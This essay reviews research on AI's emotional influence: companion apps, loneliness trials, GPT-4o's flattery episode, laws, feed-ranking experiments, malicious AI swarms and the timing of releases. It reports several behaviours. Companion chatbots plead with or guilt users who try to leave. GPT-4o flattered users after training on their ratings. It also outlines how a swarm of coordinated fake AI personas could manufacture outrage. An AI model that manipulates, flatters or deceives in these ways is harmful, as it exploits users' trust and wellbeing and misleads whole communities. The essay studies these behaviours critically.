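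People recognised all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. The claim to need the user and the description of physical restraint also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not make them more inclined to quit or complain. A company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would therefore have an incentive to keep using the hint.

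In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't require much of a relationship. However, nobody in these experiments had known the companion for months, and guilt might matter more to someone who had.

The audit doesn't show whether anyone at the five companies intended the pleading. De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish probably differs from the others because of its company's aims. A company might have told its model to keep users talking, or the pleading might have emerged from training on session length. On apps that offer thousands of fictional characters, a model might also plead because clingy lovers do so in the stories it was trained on. Flourish shows that a company can avoid the problem. However the pleading began, a company that knows its product pleads with people who want to leave, and doesn't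 change it, is choosing to keep it that way.

### Loneliness, dependence and the claimed benefits

Supporters of AI companions say the companions comfort people who have nobody else to talk to, and there is evidence for this. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking with a companion reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Kirk and colleagues cite other studies that report better mood and fewer suicidal thoughts. The review *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes long-term users of Replika who regard it as a source of friendship and support.

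The same review describes people who were both less lonely and more dependent, whom one study calls "satisfied dependents". A companion could help someone through a bad month and be hard to give up afterwards. But people who choose to use a companion differ from those who don't, so randomised trials are better evidence of its effects.

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly across the groups, but so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change might have come from something else, such as the holidays.

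The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This is a correlation. The researchers assigned participants a kind of chatbot but not an amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted for longer.

For the same amount of use, people who talked with ChatGPT aloud were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, though the advantage disappeared among heavy users. But the expressive voice also led people to use it for longer, about six minutes a day compared with four for text. Because the comparison adjusts for time spent, it leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking, and so may overstate the benefit.

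A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include a group without a chatbot. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, but the result is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for most people who try them.

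Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on mood or wider wellbeing.

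Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Some said that during the ban they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT. The chatbot may therefore have made them a little lonelier, because they no longer had to ask other people for things like recipes. This effect would not involve warmth, flattery or manipulation, and it's hard to see how a company could remove it without making the product worse.

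The result calls for caution. People knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who had may have expected to feel more sociable. Those who kept to the two-week ban also earned an $80 bonus, compared with under $6 for one day. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.

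Evidence on the people who rely most on AI companions is weaker still. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. Participants also chose for themselves whether to use a companion, so worsening wellbeing might have driven them to the app and away from their friends.

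These trials mostly rule out large effects on ordinary users over a few weeks. They could still miss serious harm to a few vulnerable people, because it would barely change an average over a thousand participants. They also provide little evidence about someone who has talked with the same AI companion every night for two years, or about chatbots designed for therapy.

### The rise and fall of GPT-4o

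On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. The update made the model flatter users so heavily that they began posting examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's explanation fits the account of flattery above. The company had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision a mistake. By this account, the flattery was an unintended result of trying to make ChatGPT popular and paying too little attention to a warning.

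In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost at once. Some users were annoyed that the change had disrupted their work, while others were grieving. One user, whose post got 10,000 upvotes, said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human".

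Within days, Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake. Paying users could choose GPT-4o again until 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT, this time after two weeks' notice. The company said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, some of whom protested again.

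The episode shows that people can become attached to a general-purpose assistant that nobody sold to them as a companion. Their grief was probably sincere, and it resembles that of Replika users. De Freitas and colleagues note that those users reacted as if bereaved when the company removed erotic roleplay. But a Reddit forum is a poor guide to how common such feelings are, because people who didn't care about the change had no reason to post.

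The GPT-4o episode tells us much less about intent. If OpenAI had been cultivating attachment to keep customers, it probably wouldn't have removed the model they were attached to, and Platformer thought Altman seemed surprised by the reaction. After August, he knew about the attachment, and OpenAI was now earning money from it by offering GPT-4o to paying users. The protests did bring the model back, so attachment might in principle help a model survive, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to achieve that.

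### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative AI techniques since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban does not require intent to manipulate, but it applies only where significant harm is reasonably likely. It might cover a chatbot whose pleas to stay keep a depressed teenager awake every night, but probably not one whose plea keeps a healthy adult online for another 40 seconds.

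A second ban, with the same harm condition, covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lonely but otherwise healthy adult may get no extra protection from this ban.

American states have mostly required companies to inform users and to respond to emergencies. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. It adds protections for users the company knows are children, including reminders every three hours to take a break, and lets people sue if a violation harms them. Neither law prohibits companies from offering companions that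 produce pleading messages when an adult wants to leave.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human probably do little against this kind of pressure. Participants in the farewell experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and many stayed anyway. More specific warnings may work better. In an experiment with 488 people, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that labelled each manipulative tactic as a chatbot used it and explained the chatbot's aim. The beliefs of people who saw the labels shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden goal. The experiment did not measure attachment, and the researchers had built the manipulative chatbot themselves, so they knew its goal.

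China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address feelings more directly. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and told companies not to design services to replace human contact or make users addicted. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave. Under that wording, a companion that responded to a goodbye by trying to keep the user from leaving could break the rules even if the user was not harmed.

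## Whether AI systems can shift the mood of a population

In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, four weeks of daily chats made no measurable difference to people's wellbeing. That doesn't settle whether AI can change public mood, because an effect too small to detect in 2,000 people could still matter across 200 million. AI might change public mood in at least three ways. Software that ranks posts affects which emotions people see others express. Automated accounts can fill a network with posts expressing emotions that nobody feels. And a chatbot company can change the tone of millions of private conversations at once.

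### Why a tiny average change could matter

Suppose anxiety scores across a country's population form a bell curve, and people count as severely anxious if they score more than 2 standard deviations above the average. That is about 2.3% of the population, or 22,750 people in every million. Then a change to a very popular app raises everyone's anxiety by 0.02 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, and nobody would notice it in themselves. But the share of people above the same cutoff rises to about 2.4%, which is roughly 1,100 more people in every million.

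The lives of those 1,100 people have barely changed, because each was already just below the line and moved by half a point. The extra cases matter mainly if such a small shift has practical effects near the line, such as people starting to miss work.

The average increase in anxiety would also be 0.02 standard deviations if 1% of people became more anxious by 2 standard deviations and everyone else stayed the same. That would be much worse, because about 4,800 more people per million would cross the line, many of them by a long way. An experiment that reported only the average couldn't distinguish the two cases.

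Ordinary surveys would miss both. If a pollster questions 1,000 people in March and another 1,000 in April, the margin of error on the change in average mood is about 0.09 standard deviations, more than four times the effect. Shrinking the margin to 0.02 would take about 19,000 people each month. Even then, the pollster would not know what caused the change, because the weather and the news also differ between March and April.

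Counting emotional words in people's posts makes it easier to study a much larger sample. The best-known experiment on public mood used this method, so critics can fairly question whether it measured mood at all.

### Facebook's experiment of 2012

For one week in January 2012, Facebook deliberately hid more of friends' posts from people's News Feeds than it normally did. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) examined whether feelings spread between people who only read each other's posts. Psychologists had mostly studied this spread, which they call emotional contagion, face to face.

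The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. For one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the person loaded the feed. For another group, the same applied to posts containing a negative word. Two control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in everything the participants posted that week.

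Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of all the words they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raised the share of positive words by 0.06. These effects ranged from about 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote fewer than 200 words each on average during the one-week study, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word every five or six weeks.

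Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations was not negligible, because at Facebook's size in early 2013 it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But those expressions were words in status updates, which are evidence about mood only if they reflect how people felt. The software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so "I'm not happy about this" could count as positive.

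People may also change what they post out of tact. Someone whose friends all seem miserable may keep her holiday photographs to herself without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues reply that copying can't fully explain the results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. Tact could explain that too, since good news is easier to share when nobody else is complaining. They also point out that scores from this software correlate with what people report about their own wellbeing. The correlation makes the software reasonable for telling cheerful people from gloomy ones, but it is weak evidence that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in feeling.

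The public argument afterwards was mostly about consent. Kramer and colleagues had treated agreement to Facebook's general data policy as informed consent to the experiment. Cornell University, where two of them worked, had decided that its ethics programme didn't apply because Facebook ran the study for its own purposes. Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, responded in July 2014 with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American rules on research with human subjects, and that the journal stood by its decision to publish. But he was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

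The experiment is better evidence that a company can alter people's feeds than that it can change their moods. Facebook adjusted the emotional content of hundreds of thousands of feeds without asking users, and the effect it found was tiny and hard to interpret.

### Newer experiments on feeds

A later study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), examined Twitter a few months before it became X. Twitter's algorithm predicted which tweets a user would reply to, share or linger over, and ranked tweets accordingly. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users read them all in random order and rated how each made them feel.

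The algorithm's choices made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09, but also happier by 0.12, so the algorithm seems to have favoured emotional tweets of most kinds. Among political tweets, anger stood out, at 0.37 standard deviations.

This could happen without anyone at Twitter wanting to make users angry, because a system that predicts replies will rank angry tweets highly if they get more replies. Participants rated the political tweets Twitter's system chose as less worth seeing than the recent ones, so it wasn't simply giving people what they wanted. But these are reactions to single tweets, and they may fade within hours.

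In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's real feeds for a week. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and had them install a browser extension. Whenever someone opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and a language model scored its political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

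After three days without changes, the extension began moving an average of about 85 hostile posts a day far down some participants' feeds. It added about 11 hostile posts a day to other participants' feeds. The researchers took these posts from the feeds of people in the study. Control groups kept their normal feeds. The researchers occasionally used a coloured post to ask participants how angry or sad they felt at that moment, from 0 to 100.

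People who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad than the control group. People who saw more were 5.1 points angrier and 4.4 points sadder. Adding 11 posts therefore had about as much effect as demoting 85. This is probably because the questions appeared just after where the extension had added or removed a hostile post, so the answers may mostly reflect a reaction to that post.

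The day after the experiment ended, the researchers asked how often people had felt these emotions on social media over the past week. The groups did not differ significantly, which suggests the anger passed quickly, although a five-point scale and a week's memory might miss a small difference. The change in feelings about the other party did last until that final survey. On a 100-degree scale, those feelings were 2.1 degrees warmer among people who had seen less hostility and 2.5 degrees cooler among those who had seen more. Piccardi and colleagues, who published the final version in *Science* in November 2025, say this is about as much as American partisan hostility changes in three years.

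About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. So rearranging what people read can make them angrier for a few minutes, and most won't realise. Facebook's word counter of 2012 could only do this crudely, whereas a language model can pick out a hostile post that contains no angry words.

This may not change how people feel over months. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 4,965 Americans used either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. But switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on people's wellbeing or on hostility between the parties. Moving back to the chronological feed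 did not reverse the political effect, partly because people kept following activists they had found through the algorithm.

The largest of these experiments tested the effect of leaving a platform entirely. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. At the end, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

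Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. They cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions. If the Facebook effect were the same for everyone and applied to severe distress in the bell-curve example, about 3,000 fewer people per million would be above the line.

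Adjusting a feed's ranking would probably change users' average mood less than taking the whole product away. This isn't a strict limit, because leaving Facebook also means losing contact with friends, which may have offset part of the benefit. A company could also deliberately make a feed much nastier than the one people left in 2020. Most of the time people saved went to other apps on their phones, so the experiment partly compared Facebook with its competitors.

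These trials may also miss effects that only appear when everyone is affected. If one person leaves Facebook, her friends are still on it, and still as cheerful or angry as before. If a whole town left, people might see more of each other. A feed that makes people angry might also lead them to write angrier posts, which would then appear in the control group's feeds. An experiment that compares individuals can't detect an effect that spreads to both groups. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the results could differ if many users left together.

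### Filling a network with generated posts

People who don't own a platform can't change how it ranks posts, but they can add posts to it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents may soon do this much better than older networks of fake accounts. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

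Imagine a town where people are discussing the closure of a swimming pool in an online group, and someone wants them to be furious about it. A swarm might work like this:

1. **Persistent identities.** Months before the closure, 100 accounts join the group. Each has a face, a job and its own way of writing, and remembers what it has said about its children.
2. **Coordination.** When the news breaks, one account accuses the council of lying, another asks an innocent question and a third reluctantly agrees with the first. They like each other's posts. They also write in different styles and at different hours, because software that detects fake accounts often looks for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.
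3. **Continual testing.** The accounts try several complaints, and the one about disabled swimmers gets the most replies. Within an hour, they are all posting versions of it.
4. **False consensus.** Residents see the same anger from people who seem to have nothing to do with each other, and conclude that most of the town is angry.

A fairly small swarm could make a group look much angrier than it is. Say the group has 400 real members who each post once a week about the pool, and 40 of them are furious. If the 100 false accounts each add three furious posts a week, 340 of the 700 posts are furious, or 49%, although only 10% of the real members feel that way.

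At this stage no resident is any angrier, but a researcher who counted angry posts would report that anger had risen nearly fivefold, and a councillor who read the group's posts might reopen the pool. Someone would have to survey a random sample of people known to be residents to learn the real mood.

The real mood changes only if residents adopt the feeling they think their neighbours have. Schroeder and colleagues argue that they will, because people take more account of what their peers seem to think than of evidence. They are careful to call these harms conditional, however, and much of the argument is still a projection:

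| Step | What people have observed | What Schroeder and colleagues project |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | AI can write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than ones written by people | False members who live in a community for long periods and slowly change its language and norms |
| Coordination | Developers have built systems in which several AI agents remember, plan and communicate | One operator running thousands of personas that partly organise themselves |
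| Testing | Platforms already produce the engagement data that a swarm would need | Millions of small tests, with the best versions spreading at machine speed |
| False consensus | Simple networks of fake accounts repeat messages to simulate agreement | An apparent majority that seems to include both political sides |

Fake videos and invented news outlets appeared around the 2024 elections in several countries. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *The New Influence War*, takes AI propaganda in Taiwan and India to mean that the threat is "already here". That goes too far, since a fake video isn't a swarm under the definition the institute itself summarises. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about African countries, separates the cases more carefully, using four levels of capability. False personas that divide a message among themselves but are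 still mostly directed by people reach only the second level. Someone who runs 50 fake accounts and has a chatbot write the posts would belong there.

Schroeder and colleagues report that the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of the material. They think the cost and slowness of human workers limited the operation, and that AI would remove those limits. But cheaper posts would not by themselves reach more readers, and foreign networks of fake accounts still struggled to find any during the 2026 midterms. A swarm that first joined existing communities would have a better chance, so the first step of the swimming-pool example is the most important one to monitor.

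The experiment on hostile posts comes closest to testing whether a swarm could change people's feelings. Eleven extra hostile posts a day made people angrier in the moment. But humans had written those posts, and the extension guaranteed them a place in the feed, whereas a swarm would have to get its posts into the feed without that help.

If one swarm argued for closing the pool and another for keeping it open, their effects on opinion might cancel out, but together they could make people angrier than either would alone. Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning swarms could calm people down, since platforms tend to reward outrage and honest campaigners can't use fake identities.

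Suspicion could also do some of the damage, because people who learn that a forum is full of fake accounts may stop trusting the real members, so some operators might even welcome being caught. Schroeder and colleagues also mention possible benefits, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on accountable journalism. They expect platforms to step in before too many users leave, though probably only as far as their profits require.

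### One tone in millions of private conversations

Without a social media feed or false accounts, a chatbot company can change its model's tone for everyone in a few days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A model can also influence people without anyone planning it. GPT-4o's default historical summaries moved readers' opinions slightly in a liberal direction, although nobody had asked for a slant.

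The British trial of warm and cold chatbots provides the best evidence on feelings, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a shift of 0.02 standard deviations. Its results are compatible with about 1,100 more people per million in severe distress, about 1,100 fewer, or no change. The trial also compared very different versions of a model. A typical update would change the tone less and presumably have a smaller effect.

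The American experiment in which people gave up AI assistants found an effect on loneliness that was larger, in standard deviations, than the effect of leaving Facebook on emotional state. However, it found no effect on mood, and the chatbot's tone probably had little to do with the result.

AI systems may also move people's moods in different directions. Because chatbots tend to mirror their users, a sad person might become slightly sadder and a cheerful one slightly more cheerful. The average would then stay the same while the distribution widened. A 1% increase in the standard deviation would put about 1,100 more people per million above the line for severe anxiety, the same number as in the first example, and 1,100 more at the calm end.

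A chatbot company could test this fairly easily by giving a new tone to a random half of its users, waiting a month, and asking both halves how they had been feeling. Counting emotional words in the chats instead would repeat Facebook's problem, because people may write more warmly to a warm chatbot without feeling any better. With about 40,000 people in each half, the company would have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, and it could compare the spread of the answers as well as the average.

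To find out whether the feeling passes from users to the people around them, the company would have to change the chatbot's tone in some towns and not others, then survey residents who never use it. That would take a much larger sample, because people in the same town share weather, local news and employers.

Doing any of this in secret would revive the dispute over consent. Asking for consent first would limit the test to people who agree to take part, who may not be typical, but the test would still be possible. Allcott and colleagues recruited more than 35,000 volunteers for their two experiments, nearly half the number the simpler version would need.

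## Whether the timing of a release changes public reaction

A chatbot company can test a new tone on a random half of its users, but it can't launch the same model in both March and June and compare the reactions. Researchers have learned more about timing from fields with many dated announcements, such as companies' financial reports and government orders, where a well-chosen date seems able to delay a reaction or reduce news coverage. AI launches are too few and too different to give a clear answer, and most suspicious-looking dates also have an innocent explanation.

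### How a date could matter

An announcement competes with other news. An American network's evening news lasts 30 minutes, so a long report on an election leaves less time for everything else. The release date also affects how long people have to check a claim before they act on it. If a company says its model passed a safety test, outsiders may need weeks to repeat the test.

What people already know can also affect their reaction. A warning about AI-assisted hacking will probably seem more urgent the week after criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Companies can prepare an audience by giving notice or releasing a product in stages. Notice doesn't always help, though. Users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning, and some protested again when it gave them two weeks' notice.

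All of this matters more when there is a deadline. Voters and investors act on what they believe on the day of the vote or share sale, and they can't undo their decision if they learn a week later that a claim was false.

A company with good news wants a quiet day and plenty of time for people to check its claims, while a company with bad news wants a busy day and little time for checking. One oddly timed release therefore means little, but it would be suspicious if a company kept releasing bad news on busy days and good news on quiet ones.

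### Earnings, executive orders and military attacks

DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, compared 8,166 earnings announcements made on Fridays with 135,417 made on other weekdays. They measured the gap in share price changes between companies with very good results and those with very bad ones. For Friday announcements, the immediate response was 15% smaller, but the delayed response over the following weeks was 70% larger. The delayed response made up about 60% of the total for Friday announcements, compared with 40% for other days.

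Their explanation is that some investors are distracted by the approaching weekend and catch up later. If so, the share price ends up the same whichever day the company chooses. A Friday announcement might therefore help a manager who wants to sell shares next week, but not one who cares about the price next year. The companies that announced on Fridays were also about 10% smaller than the others and had worse results. The finding held when DellaVigna and Pollet adjusted for size and several other differences, but they accept that they couldn't adjust for everything.

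Later work casts doubt on the role of Fridays. *Ed deHaan* (Simmons, 2014) describes a study by deHaan, an accounting professor at Stanford, and two colleagues. They measured attention to more than 120,000 earnings announcements from 2000 to 2011 directly, by counting news articles, Google searches and downloads of the companies' filings, and by timing how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. Attention didn't drop on Fridays, but it did drop outside trading hours and on days when many companies reported at once.

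Companies nevertheless announced worse results on Fridays, as well as at the times when attention really was low. DeHaan argues that moving an announcement takes little effort, so a manager may try it even if it only might work. After the market closed on Friday 30 March 2012, the coupon company Groupon filed a correction that increased its reported loss, and its shares were down 9% within the hour. A company that releases bad news on a Friday may well be trying to avoid attention, but it may not succeed.

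Governments seem to time their actions as well. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compared the dates of Israeli attacks on Palestinians with American political and sports calendars. Between 2001 and 2011, Israel attacked on 53.2% of the days just before major American events and on 38.7% of other days, according to *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017). The researchers found no such pattern in Palestinian attacks.

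Two details make coincidence less likely. The pattern appeared only for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and attract bad publicity. It also didn't appear for targeted killings, which the Israeli army considers too urgent to postpone.

Emotional coverage may explain why attacks are timed for the day before a big event rather than the day itself. American television reported the number of victims equally often on the day of an attack and the day after, but next-day reports were much more likely to include personal stories about the victims, interviews with relatives and pictures of funerals. If a big event filled the news on that second day, viewers would see less of the coverage most likely to move them.

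Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, found a similar pattern in the executive orders that American presidents signed from 1979 to 2016. When the top three stories on the evening news ran five minutes longer, the chance that the president had signed an order the day before was 2.3 percentage points higher, on a baseline of 10%. This pattern appeared only when the opposing party controlled Congress and was likely to complain.

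They also checked whether the timing could have helped the president. Big stories crowded out coverage of the orders, and under a hostile Congress, coverage of an order was associated with a fall in the president's approval rating. This fits the idea that a busy news day protects a president, but doesn't prove it, because the orders that got the most coverage may also have been the ones people disliked most.

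In both political studies, the pattern appeared only with predictable events, such as elections, and not with earthquakes and other surprises, which officials can't plan around. This helps test for intent, because an accidental link between busy news and government action should appear for surprises too.

The studies provide more evidence of how officials and managers try to time releases than of what the timing achieves. Share prices, news coverage and approval ratings gave some sign of the public's reaction, but nobody asked people how they felt.

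### Less time to find a flaw

Suppose a company publishes a report claiming that its new model is safe before parliament votes on AI rules. The report is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it's flawed, the probability that critics expose the flaw before the vote is 0.8 if the company publishes a month ahead, and 0.2 if it publishes the evening before. Nobody finds a flaw in a sound report.

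In a hypothetical set of 200 reports, 100 are sound and 100 are flawed. With early publication, critics expose 80 of the flawed reports, so 120 reports reach the vote with no known flaw. Since 100 of those are sound, a member of parliament should be 83% confident that any one of them is sound. With late publication, critics expose only 20, so 180 reports remain and the confidence should be 56%. In general, if sound and flawed reports are equally common and critics expose a flaw with probability *d*, the confidence should be 1/(2 − *d*).

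A company with a sound report does better by publishing early, because it ends up with 83% confidence instead of the 56% it would get by publishing late. A company that knows its report is flawed does better by waiting. It averages 44% if it publishes late but only 17% if it publishes early, when it has a 20% chance of reaching 83% and otherwise ends up with none.

Readers can work this out too, which makes lateness itself a piece of evidence. Suppose 30% of sound reports come late, because the work took longer than planned, and 60% of flawed reports do:

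| Publication | Sound reports that survive | Flawed reports that survive | Confidence in a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 | 8 | 90% |
| Late | 30 | 48 | 38% |

The company now loses some credibility by waiting, but waiting still benefits it if the report is flawed. Average confidence is 31% after late publication and 18% after early publication. Readers can't dismiss late reports entirely, because some honest companies do finish late.

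Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2017), in *When to Drop a Bombshell*, developed a general theory of how people time the release of information. In their model, someone with good information releases it as soon as they have it, while someone with bad information tends to hold it back. They tested this on 15 scandals involving first-term American presidents, which they classed as real or fake by what later emerged. Holden (2020), in *Vital Signs*, gives "Billygate" as an example of a fake scandal. It was a claim in October 1980 that President Carter's brother was an agent of Libyan influence.

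The fake scandals tended to come later, but over the whole presidential term a pattern that strong would appear by chance about 11% of the time. For the last 60 weeks before the election, the figure is only 0.3%, but that comparison covers just ten scandals, so reclassifying one or two might change the result.

Gratton and his colleagues found better support in a much larger set of share sales from 1983 to 2016. Companies that later beat the market had tended to leave investors more time between announcing the sale and the first day of trading. Investors seem to treat timing as evidence in other cases too. According to Simmons, when a company schedules its results for a Friday, its shares fall before anyone has seen the results.

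AI announcements often contain claims that take time to check. Chan looked at several of them in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* in July 2024. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude on more than half of the tests both had taken. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on a standard exam, but the model had reasoned step by step and its rivals hadn't. It scored 87.2% with the same method as the others.

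Anyone who chose a model on launch day would have had only the company's account to rely on. But the companies may not have meant to mislead. Chan points out that measuring a model's performance is hard, partly because rivals update their models without saying much about it. Anthropic also included a footnote about higher reported scores for GPT-4, and OpenAI's caption mentioned the step-by-step reasoning. The problems were with the announcements' content, and there is no sign that either company picked its date to escape scrutiny.

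### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said the full version was too dangerous to release. It published a small version straight away, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, but the episode started an argument about staged release that still continues.

The innocent explanation for OpenAI's delay is that nobody knew what people would do with a program that wrote fairly convincing text. A company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so it makes sense to start with a weak version and watch for misuse. The strategic explanation is that withholding a model makes people curious about it. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg takes this view in a Straits Times column, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Olson writes that when OpenAI eventually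 released the model, nothing happened except that people became more intrigued by the company's work.

The lack of a disaster isn't strong evidence that OpenAI was wrong to delay the release. If the company had thought there was a 10% chance of serious misuse, a delay would have been reasonable, even though it would have looked unnecessary afterwards nine times out of ten. The nine-month delay may also have given people time to get used to machine-written text.

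OpenAI's actions between the stages would be more useful evidence of its motives. A cautious company would say in advance what it was watching for and what would make it stop, then use the wait to look. If it mainly wanted publicity, it would focus on the announcement and might release the next version whenever interest began to fade. Even clear evidence of caution wouldn't show how the delay affected the public, because nobody knows how people would have reacted to the full model in February.

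### Two launches on the same day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026. The shared date alone doesn't establish that one company was trying to spoil the other's launch.

AI companies could quite plausibly launch products on the same day by coincidence. If two companies each launched 12 products a year on random working days, they would share at least one launch day in about 45% of years. Shared launch days are more likely in practice because companies avoid Mondays, Fridays and holidays, and because there are more than two AI companies.

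A company might also change its release date without wanting to manipulate anyone. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each launch an AI product now, or test it and launch later. Whoever launches first gains a larger share of the market. If the product turns out to be dangerous, its maker pays for only part of the harm. The companies may then both launch early, even though they would make more money in total if both waited. In some versions of the model, each launches early only because it expects the other to.

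The same model can also produce a delay, because a company that can learn from its rival's mistakes may let the rival launch first. Ordinary competition can therefore lead to both simultaneous launches and long delays, even if the companies never think about the public mood.

To show that a company was trying to spoil a rival's launch, we would need to know when its model was ready and when it learned the rival's date. It would be suspicious if the company had planned to launch the following week and suddenly moved the date forward by five days. Many shared launch days, well above the number expected by chance, would also be suspicious. Journalists who receive announcements in advance could supply some of this evidence, because they know which date the company originally gave them.

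It's also unclear who would benefit from two companies launching on the same day. If AI launches resemble earnings announcements, both companies would get less attention. That would suit a company with a weak product, or one that cared more about hurting its rival than helping itself. But a contest between two famous companies is a good story, so both might get more coverage than they would have alone.

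Governments could slow the race between AI companies by making them wait before they release a system, but the companies might then race to announce their systems instead. Qi (2026) makes this argument in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. In Qi's model, companies have to settle the design before the waiting period begins, so the public gets worse systems. Minimum quality standards do better because a company can't meet them by hurrying.

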